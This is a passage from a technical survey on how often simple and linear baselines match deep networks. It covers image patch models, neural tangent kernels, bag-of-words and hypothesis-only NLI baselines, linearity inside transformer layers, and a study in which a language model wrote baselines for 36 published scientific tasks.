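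Brendel and Bethge proposed using BagNets in medical imaging, and *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) describes a system for diagnosing muscle disease that pairs a BagNet-33 with a second branch for global features. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) applies a similar idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Its Hindered Transformer also adds up contributions from separate patches, but it weights them with an attention step that uses all the patches at once, so changing one patch can alter how much the others count. Although the final score is a sum, hiding two distant patches need not have the same effect as hiding each one separately and adding the two effects.

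### Features that need no labels

A BagNet learns its patch features from the labels. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, showed how well a model can do without that. They cut random 6 × 6 patches from the training images, evened out their brightness and contrast, and whitened them, which removes the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels. A clustering method named k-means then found up to 4,000 typical patches, or centroids. To describe a new patch, the model measures its distance zₖ to each centroid k and computes

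fₖ = max(0, average distance − zₖ)

If the distances to four centroids are 2, 5, 6 and 7, for example, the average is 5 and the features are 3, 0, 0 and 0. The model does this at all 27 × 27 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, adds up the features within each quarter of the image, and gives the sums to a linear classifier. With 4,000 centroids, the classifier receives 16,000 numbers per image.

This reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10, more than twice the score of raw pixels and higher than any earlier published result, including 78.9% for a two-layer deep network. Much of the gain came from the choice of nonlinear function. With 1,600 centroids, the formula above gave 77.9%, while marking only the nearest centroid gave 68.6%. Coates and colleagues chose the patch size and other settings by cross-validation on the training set, so the labels had some influence on the features. The classifier also needs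 many labels. The same method got 51.5% on STL-10, which has only 100 labelled images per class.

Thiry and colleagues simplified the recipe and applied it to ImageNet. They skipped the clustering and used random patches from the training images as their dictionary. The model codes each patch of a new image with a 1 for each of the nearest 40% of dictionary patches and a 0 for the rest, then averages these codes over regions of the image. With 60,000 dictionary patches, a linear classifier on the averages reached 86.7% on CIFAR-10, or 86.9% with a smoother version of the code. AlexNet, with all its layers trained on the labels, scored 89.1%.

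In their control experiments, filling the dictionary with random noise instead of image patches lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. In a smaller model, taking the patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 lowered it by only 0.4 points. Training a dictionary of 2,048 patches on the labels changed accuracy by just 0.1 points. A single layer of patch features for CIFAR-10 therefore seems to need patches that look like pieces of real photographs, but hardly any information about the task.

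Fixed patches did less well on ImageNet. The best linear classifier on them reached 57.6% top-5 accuracy (36.0% if only the first guess counts), far better than the 44.7% of the best earlier method without learned features. But it was well below the 70.0% of BagNet-9, which also works from small patches but processes them through 50 trained layers. Fixed patches achieved 97% of AlexNet's improvement over random guessing on CIFAR-10, but only 71% on ImageNet. Limited computing power may explain part of the shortfall, because Thiry and colleagues shrank the ImageNet images and used just 2,048 patches. Even so, fixed patches are a serious alternative to features learned from the labels as an explanation of a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a much weaker one on ImageNet.

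### Freezing a network at its starting point

To linearize an image network f with weights w, researchers usually take its first-order approximation around the random starting weights w₀:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀) · (w − w₀)

A network with only two weights, f(x) = a · ReLU(bx), shows what this approximation loses. If the weights start at a = 1 and b = 2, the input x = 3 gives an output of 6. A small increase in a raises the output by 6 times that amount, and a small increase in b raises it by 3 times that amount. If both weights go up by 0.1, the true output is 6.93 and the approximation gives 6.9. If both go up by 1, the true output is 18 and the approximation gives 15. The approximation leaves out the joint effect of changing both weights, which is small as long as the changes are small.

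A linearized network has one feature for every weight. Apart from the starting output, its predictions depend on these features only through a measure of how similar they are for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, w₀) · ∇f(x′, w₀)

This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how strongly a small training step on x′ moves the output for x. In the example, K(3, 1) = 6 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 15, so training on 1 has a large effect on the output for 3. K(3, −1) is 0 because the ReLU is off at −1, so training on that input changes nothing. After training to the end with squared error, the prediction for a new image is its starting output plus a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images, Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

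Theorists care about this kernel because the approximation becomes exact for certain infinitely wide networks. In a very wide layer, each weight needs to move only slightly to cause a large change in the output, and joint effects like the missing 3 in the example vanish. This is called lazy training. The linearized model is useful in proofs because a real network that stays close to it during training converges in the same way. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that it isn't meant as an architecture for practical use. Real networks may not stay close to the linearized model, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the limit and then objects that passing information through a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

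Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, put the limit to the test. They found a way to compute the kernel exactly for convolutional networks and compared it with trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for networks that average over the whole image before the last layer:

| Layers | Trained network | Infinite-width kernel |
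|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The kernel was more accurate than the trained network at three layers and less accurate at every greater depth. Without the averaging step, it stayed ahead up to six layers but was 11 points behind at 21 layers. The best trained network beat the best kernel by about six points, and Arora and colleagues had turned off standard aids such as data augmentation to keep the comparison fair. They conclude that finite width has benefits and that theories of lazy training probably can't fully explain the success of deep networks. The kernel's 77.4% accuracy was a record for a method of its kind, but Coates and colleagues had reached 79.6% with k-means eight years earlier.

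Later kernels got close to 90% on CIFAR-10, but Thiry and colleagues point out that these methods also used statistics of the training images. One NTK method scored 82.2% without such statistics and gained 6.7 points when a patch dictionary was added. Linearizing a network of ordinary width works less well. In their comparison, a linearized five-layer network scored 65.6%, and training the whole network added 13.2 points.

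How much is lost depends on the task, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) found in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* They divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained networks to tell the groups apart. Some networks clearly beat their linearized versions, but mostly when the training set was large. With fewer examples, the weights moved less and the approximation was more accurate. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also relabelled the images according to patterns derived from the kernel itself, and on those labels the linearized networks did better. Labels made this way favour the kernel, but the result shows that nonlinear training isn't always better.

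Ordinary convolutional networks did much better than linearized ones even on data that a single weighted sum of the inputs could classify perfectly. A linearized network is not linear in its input, and its fixed features may be poorly suited even to such a simple rule.

The main difference is that a real network's kernel changes during training, while a linearized network's kernel stays fixed. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues recomputed the kernel during training and found that it became much better aligned with the labels the network was learning, and far less so with other possible labels. Earlier work had found that linearizing a network later in training removes much of the gap, but the result is no longer a simple baseline.

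Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, a measure of error that keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. By the logistic formula, a probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite score, so the weights never settle. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that with unlimited training, the network's kernel diverges from the NTK at any finite width, so the approximation eventually fails.

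Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that either penalizing movement away from the starting weights or softening the labels prevents this. Softening the labels means, for example, training toward a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. With two classes, that corresponds to a score of about 2.2, and the network can stop once it reaches it. In both cases, making the network four times as wide roughly halves the bound on its distance from the linearized version.

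Linear methods also do better when they start from a network that already has useful features. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that when fine-tuning CLIP, a family of pretrained image models, ordinary fine-tuning was consistently the most accurate, but its lead over linearized fine-tuning shrank as the models grew. For language models, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that penalizing distance from the pretrained weights can keep fine-tuning in the linear regime. A small gap in such experiments suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses features from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the task is easy for a model without those features.

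On the usual account, the hidden activations of an infinitely wide lazy network don't change during training, so any feature a researcher found there would already have been present at random initialization. That would be awkward for interpretability if real networks trained this way. St-Arnaud (2025) disputes this account in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, but the dispute may matter little in practice because realistic networks are usually not lazy, as *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) acknowledges. It still uses the kernel to search for features inside trained networks, as an educated guess and not because the theory applies to them.

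### A readable layer on top of opaque features

A more modest use of linearity is to keep a deep classifier's features fixed and make its final linear layer simple enough to read. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each class score is a weighted sum of 2,048 features, too many for anyone to inspect. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) refitted this layer with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. About 20 to 30 features per class remained, and accuracy on the first guess fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

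Reading off the largest weights of the original layer would not have worked as well, because the ten most heavily weighted features for each class are a poor summary of that layer. Its accuracy fell to 58.5% with only those features and was 55.2% with only the rest. The top ten are a fair summary of the sparse layer, whose accuracy was 69.8% with only those features and 10.8% with only the rest.

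The sparse layer also helped people predict what a model would do. Wong and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of five features that a model used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and asked which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. People chose correctly 63% of the time for the sparse model and 36% for the original, compared with 33% for guessing. The sparse layer helped with finding mistakes too. Setting one feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet, and adding a chain-link fence to a photograph could make the model label it a ballplayer.

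The refitted layer belongs to a new model, so its weights don't directly explain the original, but some of what it reveals also applies to the original. The sparse version of a language model that flags toxic comments treated words for religious groups as signs that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse version had flagged changed its prediction 74.4% of the time, and the original model labelled 62.2% of the same altered comments as harmless.

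The features remain as opaque as before. The sparse layer may show that a class depends on feature 1,204 with a weight of 0.3, but that feature is the output of dozens of nonlinear layers. Wong and colleagues had to use other interpretability methods to describe what features respond to, including images generated to activate a feature as strongly as possible. They concede that such images are often hard to make sense of for standard networks. The images in the main part of their paper come from a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. Its features are more recognizable, but it scores only 61.2% on ImageNet even with its full last layer.

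## Language: word averages, partial inputs and linear maps inside transformers

Linear models that ignore word order are much stronger baselines for text than weighted sums of pixels are for images, because a single word can reveal a lot about a text, while a single pixel reveals almost nothing about a photograph. For example, a film review that contains "superb" is probably positive. Researchers have also found nearly linear steps inside large language models, but a linear step inside a network is very different from a linear model of the text.

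### Models that ignore word order

A bag of words describes a text by how often it contains each word in a vocabulary. Words like "the" dominate the raw counts, so many systems use TF-IDF weights (term frequency times inverse document frequency). A common version is

weight of word w = (count of w in the text) × ln(N / n_w)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n_w is the number that contain w. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, "the" appears in all of them and gets a weight of ln 1 = 0. If "superb" appears in ten, it gets ln 100 ≈ 4.6 for each occurrence. These weights don't depend on the labels, so a logistic regression on them is a model on fixed features.

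A bag of words treats "superb" and "excellent" as unrelated. Word vectors, or embeddings, fix this by giving each word a list of perhaps 300 numbers. An algorithm such as GloVe learns these numbers from a huge collection of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The average of a sentence's word vectors then describes a sentence of any length in 300 numbers.

Neither description keeps the order of the words. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same counts, and both have the average

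(v_dog + v_bites + v_man) / 3

Any model that receives only this average, even a deep network, must give the same output for both sentences. Counting pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams) distinguishes the sentences, because only one contains "dog bites", but it records word order only between neighbours.

Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, improved the plain average with two small changes, neither of which uses labels. They gave each word the weight a / (a + p), where p is the word's share of all running text and a is 0.001. A word that makes up 5% of text gets a weight of about 0.02, and one that makes up 0.001% gets 0.99. They then found the direction the sentence vectors had most in common and removed it from each vector.

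They tested the result on textual similarity, where a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning. The scores in the table are correlations with the reference ratings, times 100. The competing models include recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update a hidden state as they go, and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network with extra controls on what the state retains.

| Dataset | Plain average | Weighted average | Recurrent network | Better of two LSTMs | Recurrent network without nonlinear steps |
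|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2012 | 52.5 | 56.2 | 48.1 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| STS 2013 | 42.3 | 56.6 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 56.7 |
| STS 2014 | 54.2 | 68.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| STS 2015 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 57.2 | 63.9 | 75.6 |
| SICK 2014 | 65.9 | 72.2 | 61.2 | 63.9 | 71.2 |
| Twitter 2015 | 30.3 | 48.0 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 52.9 |

The weighted average beat the ordinary recurrent network and both LSTMs on all six datasets. The last column shows a linearized network, whose activation function returns its input unchanged. It beat the ordinary recurrent network by 8 to 18 points, so the nonlinear steps apparently hurt performance on these datasets.

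All the recurrent networks learned from a separate database of paraphrases, so their scores measure how well that training transfers, not how well they could do if trained on the task itself. Any average of word vectors is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so the method would probably not have scored so well if the datasets contained many such pairs. *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings (Student Abstract)* (Karipbayeva, Sorokina and Assylbekov, 2020) also reports inconsistencies in the method's setup, derivation and evaluation.

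In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) measured how much training improves a sentence encoder. They passed pretrained word vectors through three encoders with random weights that they never updated. One multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results. The others were a random LSTM and an echo state network, a recurrent design meant for fixed random weights. Only the logistic regression on top learned from labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent, showing the best random encoder for each task. Of the trained encoders, InferSent learned from labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences.

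| Task | Plain average | Best random encoder | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentence | 91.3 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| Opinion polarity | 87.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 80.0 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 78.6 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Type of question | 81.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 88.4 |
| Which word the sentence contains | 87.5 | 97.1 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
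| Whether two clauses have changed places | 53.8 | 63.1 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 50.0 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |

Wieting and Kiela's main comparison covers ten tasks, including those in the first five rows of the table. On average, the best random encoder scored only 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, though SkipThought used older word vectors. They conclude that much of the power of sentence encoders comes from the word vectors.

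The last three rows use probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. Swapping two neighbouring words doesn't change the average of their vectors, so a probe on the average can't detect the swap and scores exactly 50%, the same as guessing, however good the word vectors are. A network with random weights that reads words in order does better than guessing, so a network can retain some information about order without training. SkipThought retains more, but this barely helps on the usual classification tasks.

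In a more recent comparison, a linear model again did about as well as or better than more complex methods, though the comparison doesn't show that it can match current language models. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) predicted applicants' SAT scores from 238,892 college admissions essays. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to represent each applicant's essays as shares of 70 topics. A linear regression on these shares explained 48.6% of the variation in scores, and adding counts of word categories such as pronouns raised this to 52.6%. XGBoost, the decision-tree method, explained 49.5% from the topics, but its typical error was slightly larger. The methods based on word vectors did worse. A convolutional network that read the words in order had a typical error of about 143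 points, compared with 125 for the linear model on topics.

Alvero and colleagues ran this comparison in 2020, and the linear model did at least as well as the convolutional network. That network was small, with 24 filters, and the study can't show whether a newer model would do better. The essays no longer exist, so nobody can repeat the comparison, and the paper's own experiments with large language models had them write essays, not predict scores. A current language model might well find signs of a high SAT score in the way an essay builds its argument, which topic shares don't record.

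### Answering with half the question missing

A partial-input baseline gets only part of the information that a task is supposed to require. Its best-known use is in natural language inference, where a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). A hypothesis-only model is given just the hypothesis. If the dataset were sound, it should do no better than a trivial predictor.

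Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and bigrams, on only the hypotheses from two large datasets. On SNLI it labelled 67.0% of hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always chose the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more genres, it got 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the baseline. DIIN, the best network in their experiments, read both the premise and the hypothesis and scored 86.5% on SNLI and 77.0% on MultiNLI. FastText therefore achieved 63% of DIIN's improvement over the baseline on SNLI and 44% on MultiNLI. A logistic regression did about as well as fastText. Poliak and colleagues found similar biases in several inference datasets the same year.

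The clues come from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers read a premise, such as an image caption, and had to write one hypothesis for each label. An easy way to contradict a caption is to negate something, so "nobody", "no" and "never" are signs of contradiction. So is "sleeping", because it contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" is another, probably because so many captions were about dogs. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", while neutral ones add details ("tall", "sad") or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" as an example of neutral.

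Each of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI appears in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so no single word reveals the label of many examples. The classifier does well by adding up many weak clues, which is what a linear model is good at. Length is also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (roughly, words) are neutral.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only model had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. On SNLI, DIIN scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that networks rely heavily on the clues and that earlier scores overstated progress. The split clearly shows the overstatement, but it is weaker evidence about how DIIN works. Both models can get an example right without using the same clue. Also, the clues in the hard examples tend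 to point to a wrong label, since the hypothesis-only model got those examples wrong. A network that had learned only the clues would do very badly on them, so DIIN's 72.7% suggests that it also makes real use of the premise.

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains shortcuts. Feng and colleagues warned in 2019 that a low score doesn't rule them out, since a shortcut may involve both sentences. In SNLI, for example, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. A rule that answers "entailment" whenever this happens would be right about 96% of the time it applied, even though it ignores word order and would conclude that "man bites dog" follows from "dog bites man". A hypothesis-only model couldn't discover this rule because it isn't given the premise.

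Removing these clues from an existing dataset is difficult. If a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a new shortcut. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) instead gives less weight in training to examples that a hypothesis-only model classifies easily. Removing this reweighting lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points. That number is hard to interpret because the ordinary SNLI test set contains the same clues as the training set, so ignoring them doesn't raise a model's score.

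Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found high hypothesis-only accuracy on datasets written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, so the models' hypotheses probably share patterns that differ from those in human writing.

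### Nearly linear layers

Large language models are transformers. They split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a vector. Dozens of layers then update these vectors. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, a small MLP that processes one token at a time. Leaving out the other tokens, a layer computes

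xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

The xₗ on the right is the residual connection, which passes the old vector on unchanged, and fₗ is what the layer adds.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected token vectors before and after each layer and measured how well a single matrix A converts the old vectors into the new ones:

linearity score = 1 − min_A ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

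X̃ and Ỹ contain the old and new vectors, centred and scaled to a total size of 1. A score of 1 means that some matrix reproduces the layer's output exactly. The layers of every model tested scored close to 1, with a reported figure of 0.99.

The residual connection can produce such a score almost by itself. Suppose a layer adds a vector a tenth as long as its input, and no matrix can predict anything about the added vector. Copying the input still accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99 of the squared length of the output, so a layer can score 0.99 even when everything it adds is nonlinear. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that real layers do add comparatively short vectors, and that linearity fell considerably when they subtracted each layer's input from its output. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) also found that the features in neighbouring layers point in very similar directions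 for most inputs.

Some other results don't depend on the residual connection. Removing a few of the most linear layers, or replacing them with matrices, did little damage to the models. With the residual connection left out, fine-tuning made every tested model more linear. The researchers also trained small models with a penalty that pulled the vectors of neighbouring layers together. Unexpectedly, this made the layers less linear. It also raised a 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language tasks from 43.3 to 46.1, which weakly suggests that the nonlinear part is useful.

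In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) computed the best linear map from input to output for each feed-forward block in three small models, leaving out the residual connection, and measured the share of the output's variance that the map explained. In GPT-2, this share was 0.996 for the third block and 0.22 for the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same size and activation function as GPT-2 but a very different pattern. Its second block scored 0.45, against 0.95 for GPT-2's. A block's linearity therefore depends on what it has learned and not just on its design. The patterns stayed much the same when Whipp replaced the Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

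A linear map can fit a block's output well and still be a poor replacement for the block. Replacing llama-160m's first block with its fitted map, which had a score of 0.96, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 76 from a base of about 41. A similar swap for GPT-2's second block raised perplexity by only about one point. A map can also score high while fitting much of the output poorly. The 0.996 for GPT-2's third block comes almost entirely from one output direction with very large values, and for the median output number, the map explained just 16% of the variance.

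Poor fitting can produce the opposite error, making a block look more nonlinear than it is. After 3,000 steps of ordinary training, a linear model of GPT-2's second block explained about 25% of the variance, although the exact solution explains 95%. In two blocks of TinyLlama, a larger model with 1.1 billion parameters, even the exact solution explained only 4% to 7%. Whipp considers this result only suggestive, but it gives little reason to expect larger models to be more linear.

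### Why the whole model is not linear

A stack of nearly linear layers can be far from linear as a whole. In the example above, the old vector accounts for 99% of the new one's squared length. If each of 32 layers adds an unpredictable part of the same relative size, and these additions are unrelated to one another, the original vector accounts for only 73% of the final squared length. The other 27% may determine which word comes next. An average over tokens can also hide rare exceptions. In some layers of one model, Razzhigaev and colleagues found a few tokens for which the linear fit had very large errors.

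A function made of exactly linear pieces can still be nonlinear overall. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a straight line on either side of zero, but it equals 1 at both −1 and 1 and 0 halfway between them, which no linear function can do. In a ReLU network, a change of wording can move the computation from one linear piece to another. Most language models use smoother activation functions, which curve instead of having corners. Attention is also nonlinear, because each token's weight depends on the text.

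If a language model were linear in its words, "not" could not reverse the sentiment of the word after it. Suppose "good" adds 2 to a sentiment score, "bad" subtracts 2, and "not" always adds the same amount n. Then "not good" is negative only if n is below −2, and "not bad" is positive only if n is above 2. No value of n meets both conditions, which is the XOR problem again.

*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a speculative blog post, makes a different claim that is easy to confuse with this one. It argues that networks represent features as directions in their hidden activations, so that one can strengthen, remove or combine features by adding and subtracting vectors. In the comments, its author agrees that the map from input to output is clearly not linear. Many interpretability tools, including probes and sparse autoencoders (models that re-express activations as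 a few active features out of a large learned dictionary), work with these directions, and can do so even when the model as a whole is highly nonlinear.

### Reading facts with a linear map

When a language model continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it has to get from a representation of the musician to one of the instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a linear map can replace this part of the computation. The map takes the vector s for the subject's last token, at some layer inside the model, and predicts the vector from which the model reads its next word:

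o ≈ βWs + b

They computed W by measuring how the model's output responds to small changes in s and averaging the result over eight examples of the relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments. They didn't train it on correct answers. This is a first-order approximation like those used for image networks, but it is taken around a hidden vector instead of the weights. The number β increases the effect of s, which the plain approximation underestimates.

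The map's fidelity is the share of new subjects for which it gives the same first token as the full model. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, and in 48% of them the map agreed with the model for a majority of subjects. Most of the published results are for the model GPT-J, and they cover only facts that the model gets right. The method failed on some relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched it on more than 6% of them. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the range of possible names may be too large to encode linearly at a single layer.

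Agreement alone could be a coincidence, so they also ran the map backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar, they calculated which change to s should produce "guitar", made that change inside the model and checked its answer. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the map's predictions matched the model's. This is good evidence that the model uses the directions the map picks out, at least for relations where the edits work.

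Factual recall is still not linear in the text, because the early layers gather facts about Miles Davis into s by nonlinear means. Only the readout is simple, as in the last layer of an image classifier. The same method worked much worse on the subject's initial word vector, before the early layers had processed it. The linear readout can still recover facts that the model's output gets wrong. When a prompt stated a false claim twice, such as that the capital of England was Oslo, GPT-J's top prediction for the next statement was correct only 2% of the time. The linear map, applied to the subject's vector inside the model, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

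Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same unevenness in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, where the map's fidelity was 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for the fathers of famous people. To find out why, they built a similar linear map from the prompt "[name] is known for", which doesn't mention any relation, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to each question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with fidelity at 0.74. Linear decoding seems to work best when the answer is already prominent in the model's representation of the subject.

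Fidelity also depends on how many answers are possible. The map did much better than this ranking predicted on the gender of first names, which has only two possible answers, and much worse on naming parents, where nearly every subject has a different answer. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β for each relation on the same subjects they scored, so their figures are somewhat too high. Because only the first token counts, a high score can mean very little. When they asked which university a person attended, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a predictor that always returned that word would have a fidelity of 59%.

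## How often simple baselines match deep networks

The ties described so far don't show how common ties are. Researchers wrote about Cora, BagNets and word averages because the results were surprising, and few people publish a paper reporting that a linear model lost by the expected margin. Listing more ties wouldn't help, because nobody knows how many comparisons went the other way. To estimate how often ties occur, someone has to choose a set of studies without knowing how the comparisons will turn out, then put about the same effort into building a baseline for each.

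### Thirty-six tasks from leading journals

In October 2026, Ellington and colleagues made the best attempt so far to measure how often simple baselines match deep networks. They took one prediction task from each of 36 open-access papers that proposed a deep learning method, preferring the task closest to the paper's main contribution. The papers appeared in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. The tasks cover eight scientific fields and range from predicting the solubility of organic compounds to estimating finger forces from neural recordings. The researchers did not use baseline results to select tasks. The sample still wasn't random, because they included only papers with public data and stopped once they had at least three tasks per field.

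A language model, Claude Opus 5, then wrote the baselines. It received the training data, the unlabeled test inputs and a description of the task. It had to write a single script, which ran once on four CPUs for at most 30 minutes. It had no GPU, internet access or pretrained networks. It made five separate attempts at each task, and the researchers took the median of those that produced valid predictions.

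They report each result as "simple baseline strength", the share of the gap between a trivial predictor's score and the network's score that the baseline covers. If the network's accuracy is 0.90, the baseline's is 0.88 and the trivial predictor's is 0.50, the strength is 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95. If the trivial predictor's accuracy were 0.80 instead, the same baseline's strength would be 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80.

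Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the network's published score on 12 tasks. The mean is lower than the median because the baseline recovered less than half of the network's improvement on six tasks, which include predicting molecular energies, binding between DNA strands and the location of proteins within a cell. The type of input doesn't explain these failures. All six tasks used raw sequences, structures written as text or atomic coordinates rather than tables of features, but the baseline did about as well as the network on several other tasks with such inputs, including RNA folding.

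These models were simple only in a loose sense. The instructions asked for "a reasonable baseline model", and only the limits on computing kept it simple. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost, and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Both kinds of model can represent XOR. The result is therefore about models that are quick to build and need little compute, not linear ones, and a tie doesn't show that a weighted sum would have been enough.

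A strength of 1 can also mean very different things, because the networks themselves improved on the floor by very different amounts:

| Task | Measure | Trivial predictor | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge-carrier properties of perovskites | R² | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Turnover rates of enzymes | R² | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| Effect of chemicals on gene expression | correlation | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Solubility of organic compounds | typical error (lower is better) | 1.10 | 0.95 |

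R² is the share of the variation that a model explains. The perovskite network explains almost all of it, so a baseline that matched it would predict almost perfectly. The enzyme network explains only about a fifth, so matching it would show mainly that neither model can predict much from these inputs.

Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with published scores and didn't retrain the networks. For 13 tasks, they scored the baseline on one split of the data, although the original study had used several splits and published a single number, sometimes an average. In at least 23 tasks, the documentation included the score Claude had to match, though Claude never had access to the test labels. Claude may also have seen the papers or the data during training. A second experiment on nine tasks makes it unlikely that Claude was just recalling answers. The median strength was 0.88 with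 the full paper and 0.82 with no text from the paper, but it fell to 0.17 when Claude had no training examples to fit a model to. Claude may still have remembered which methods tend to work.

The second experiment also showed that a baseline can depend heavily on one detail. The documentation for the finger-force task included an instruction to use a separate model for each person and each direction of movement. The baseline had a strength of 1.01 with that instruction and 0.15 without it.

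### Why simple models get most of the improvement

Long before the current networks existed, a statistician argued that high shares like these are to be expected. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, described model-building as a series of refinements that captures the largest patterns first and so has less to gain at every step. In his example, every predictor has correlation τ with the outcome and ρ with every other predictor. After d predictors, the share of the outcome's variance that remains unexplained is

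V(d) = 1 − dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If τ and ρ are both 0.5, this is 0.75 after one predictor, 0.67 after two and 0.63 after three, and it never falls below 0.5. Each predictor is equally informative by itself, but the later ones mostly repeat information from the earlier ones. Error rates have a similar limit. If a simple rule reduces errors from 40% to 15%, refinements can reduce them by at most another 15 points.

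Hand then took ten datasets at random from a larger collection and compared linear discriminant analysis, one of the earliest linear classifiers, with the best published result he could find for each. He used the same ratio as Ellington and colleagues, with the most common class as the trivial prediction. The linear method recovered 85% to 100% of the possible improvement, with a median of about 95%, and tied with the best method on two datasets. This model really was linear, but ten datasets is a small sample.

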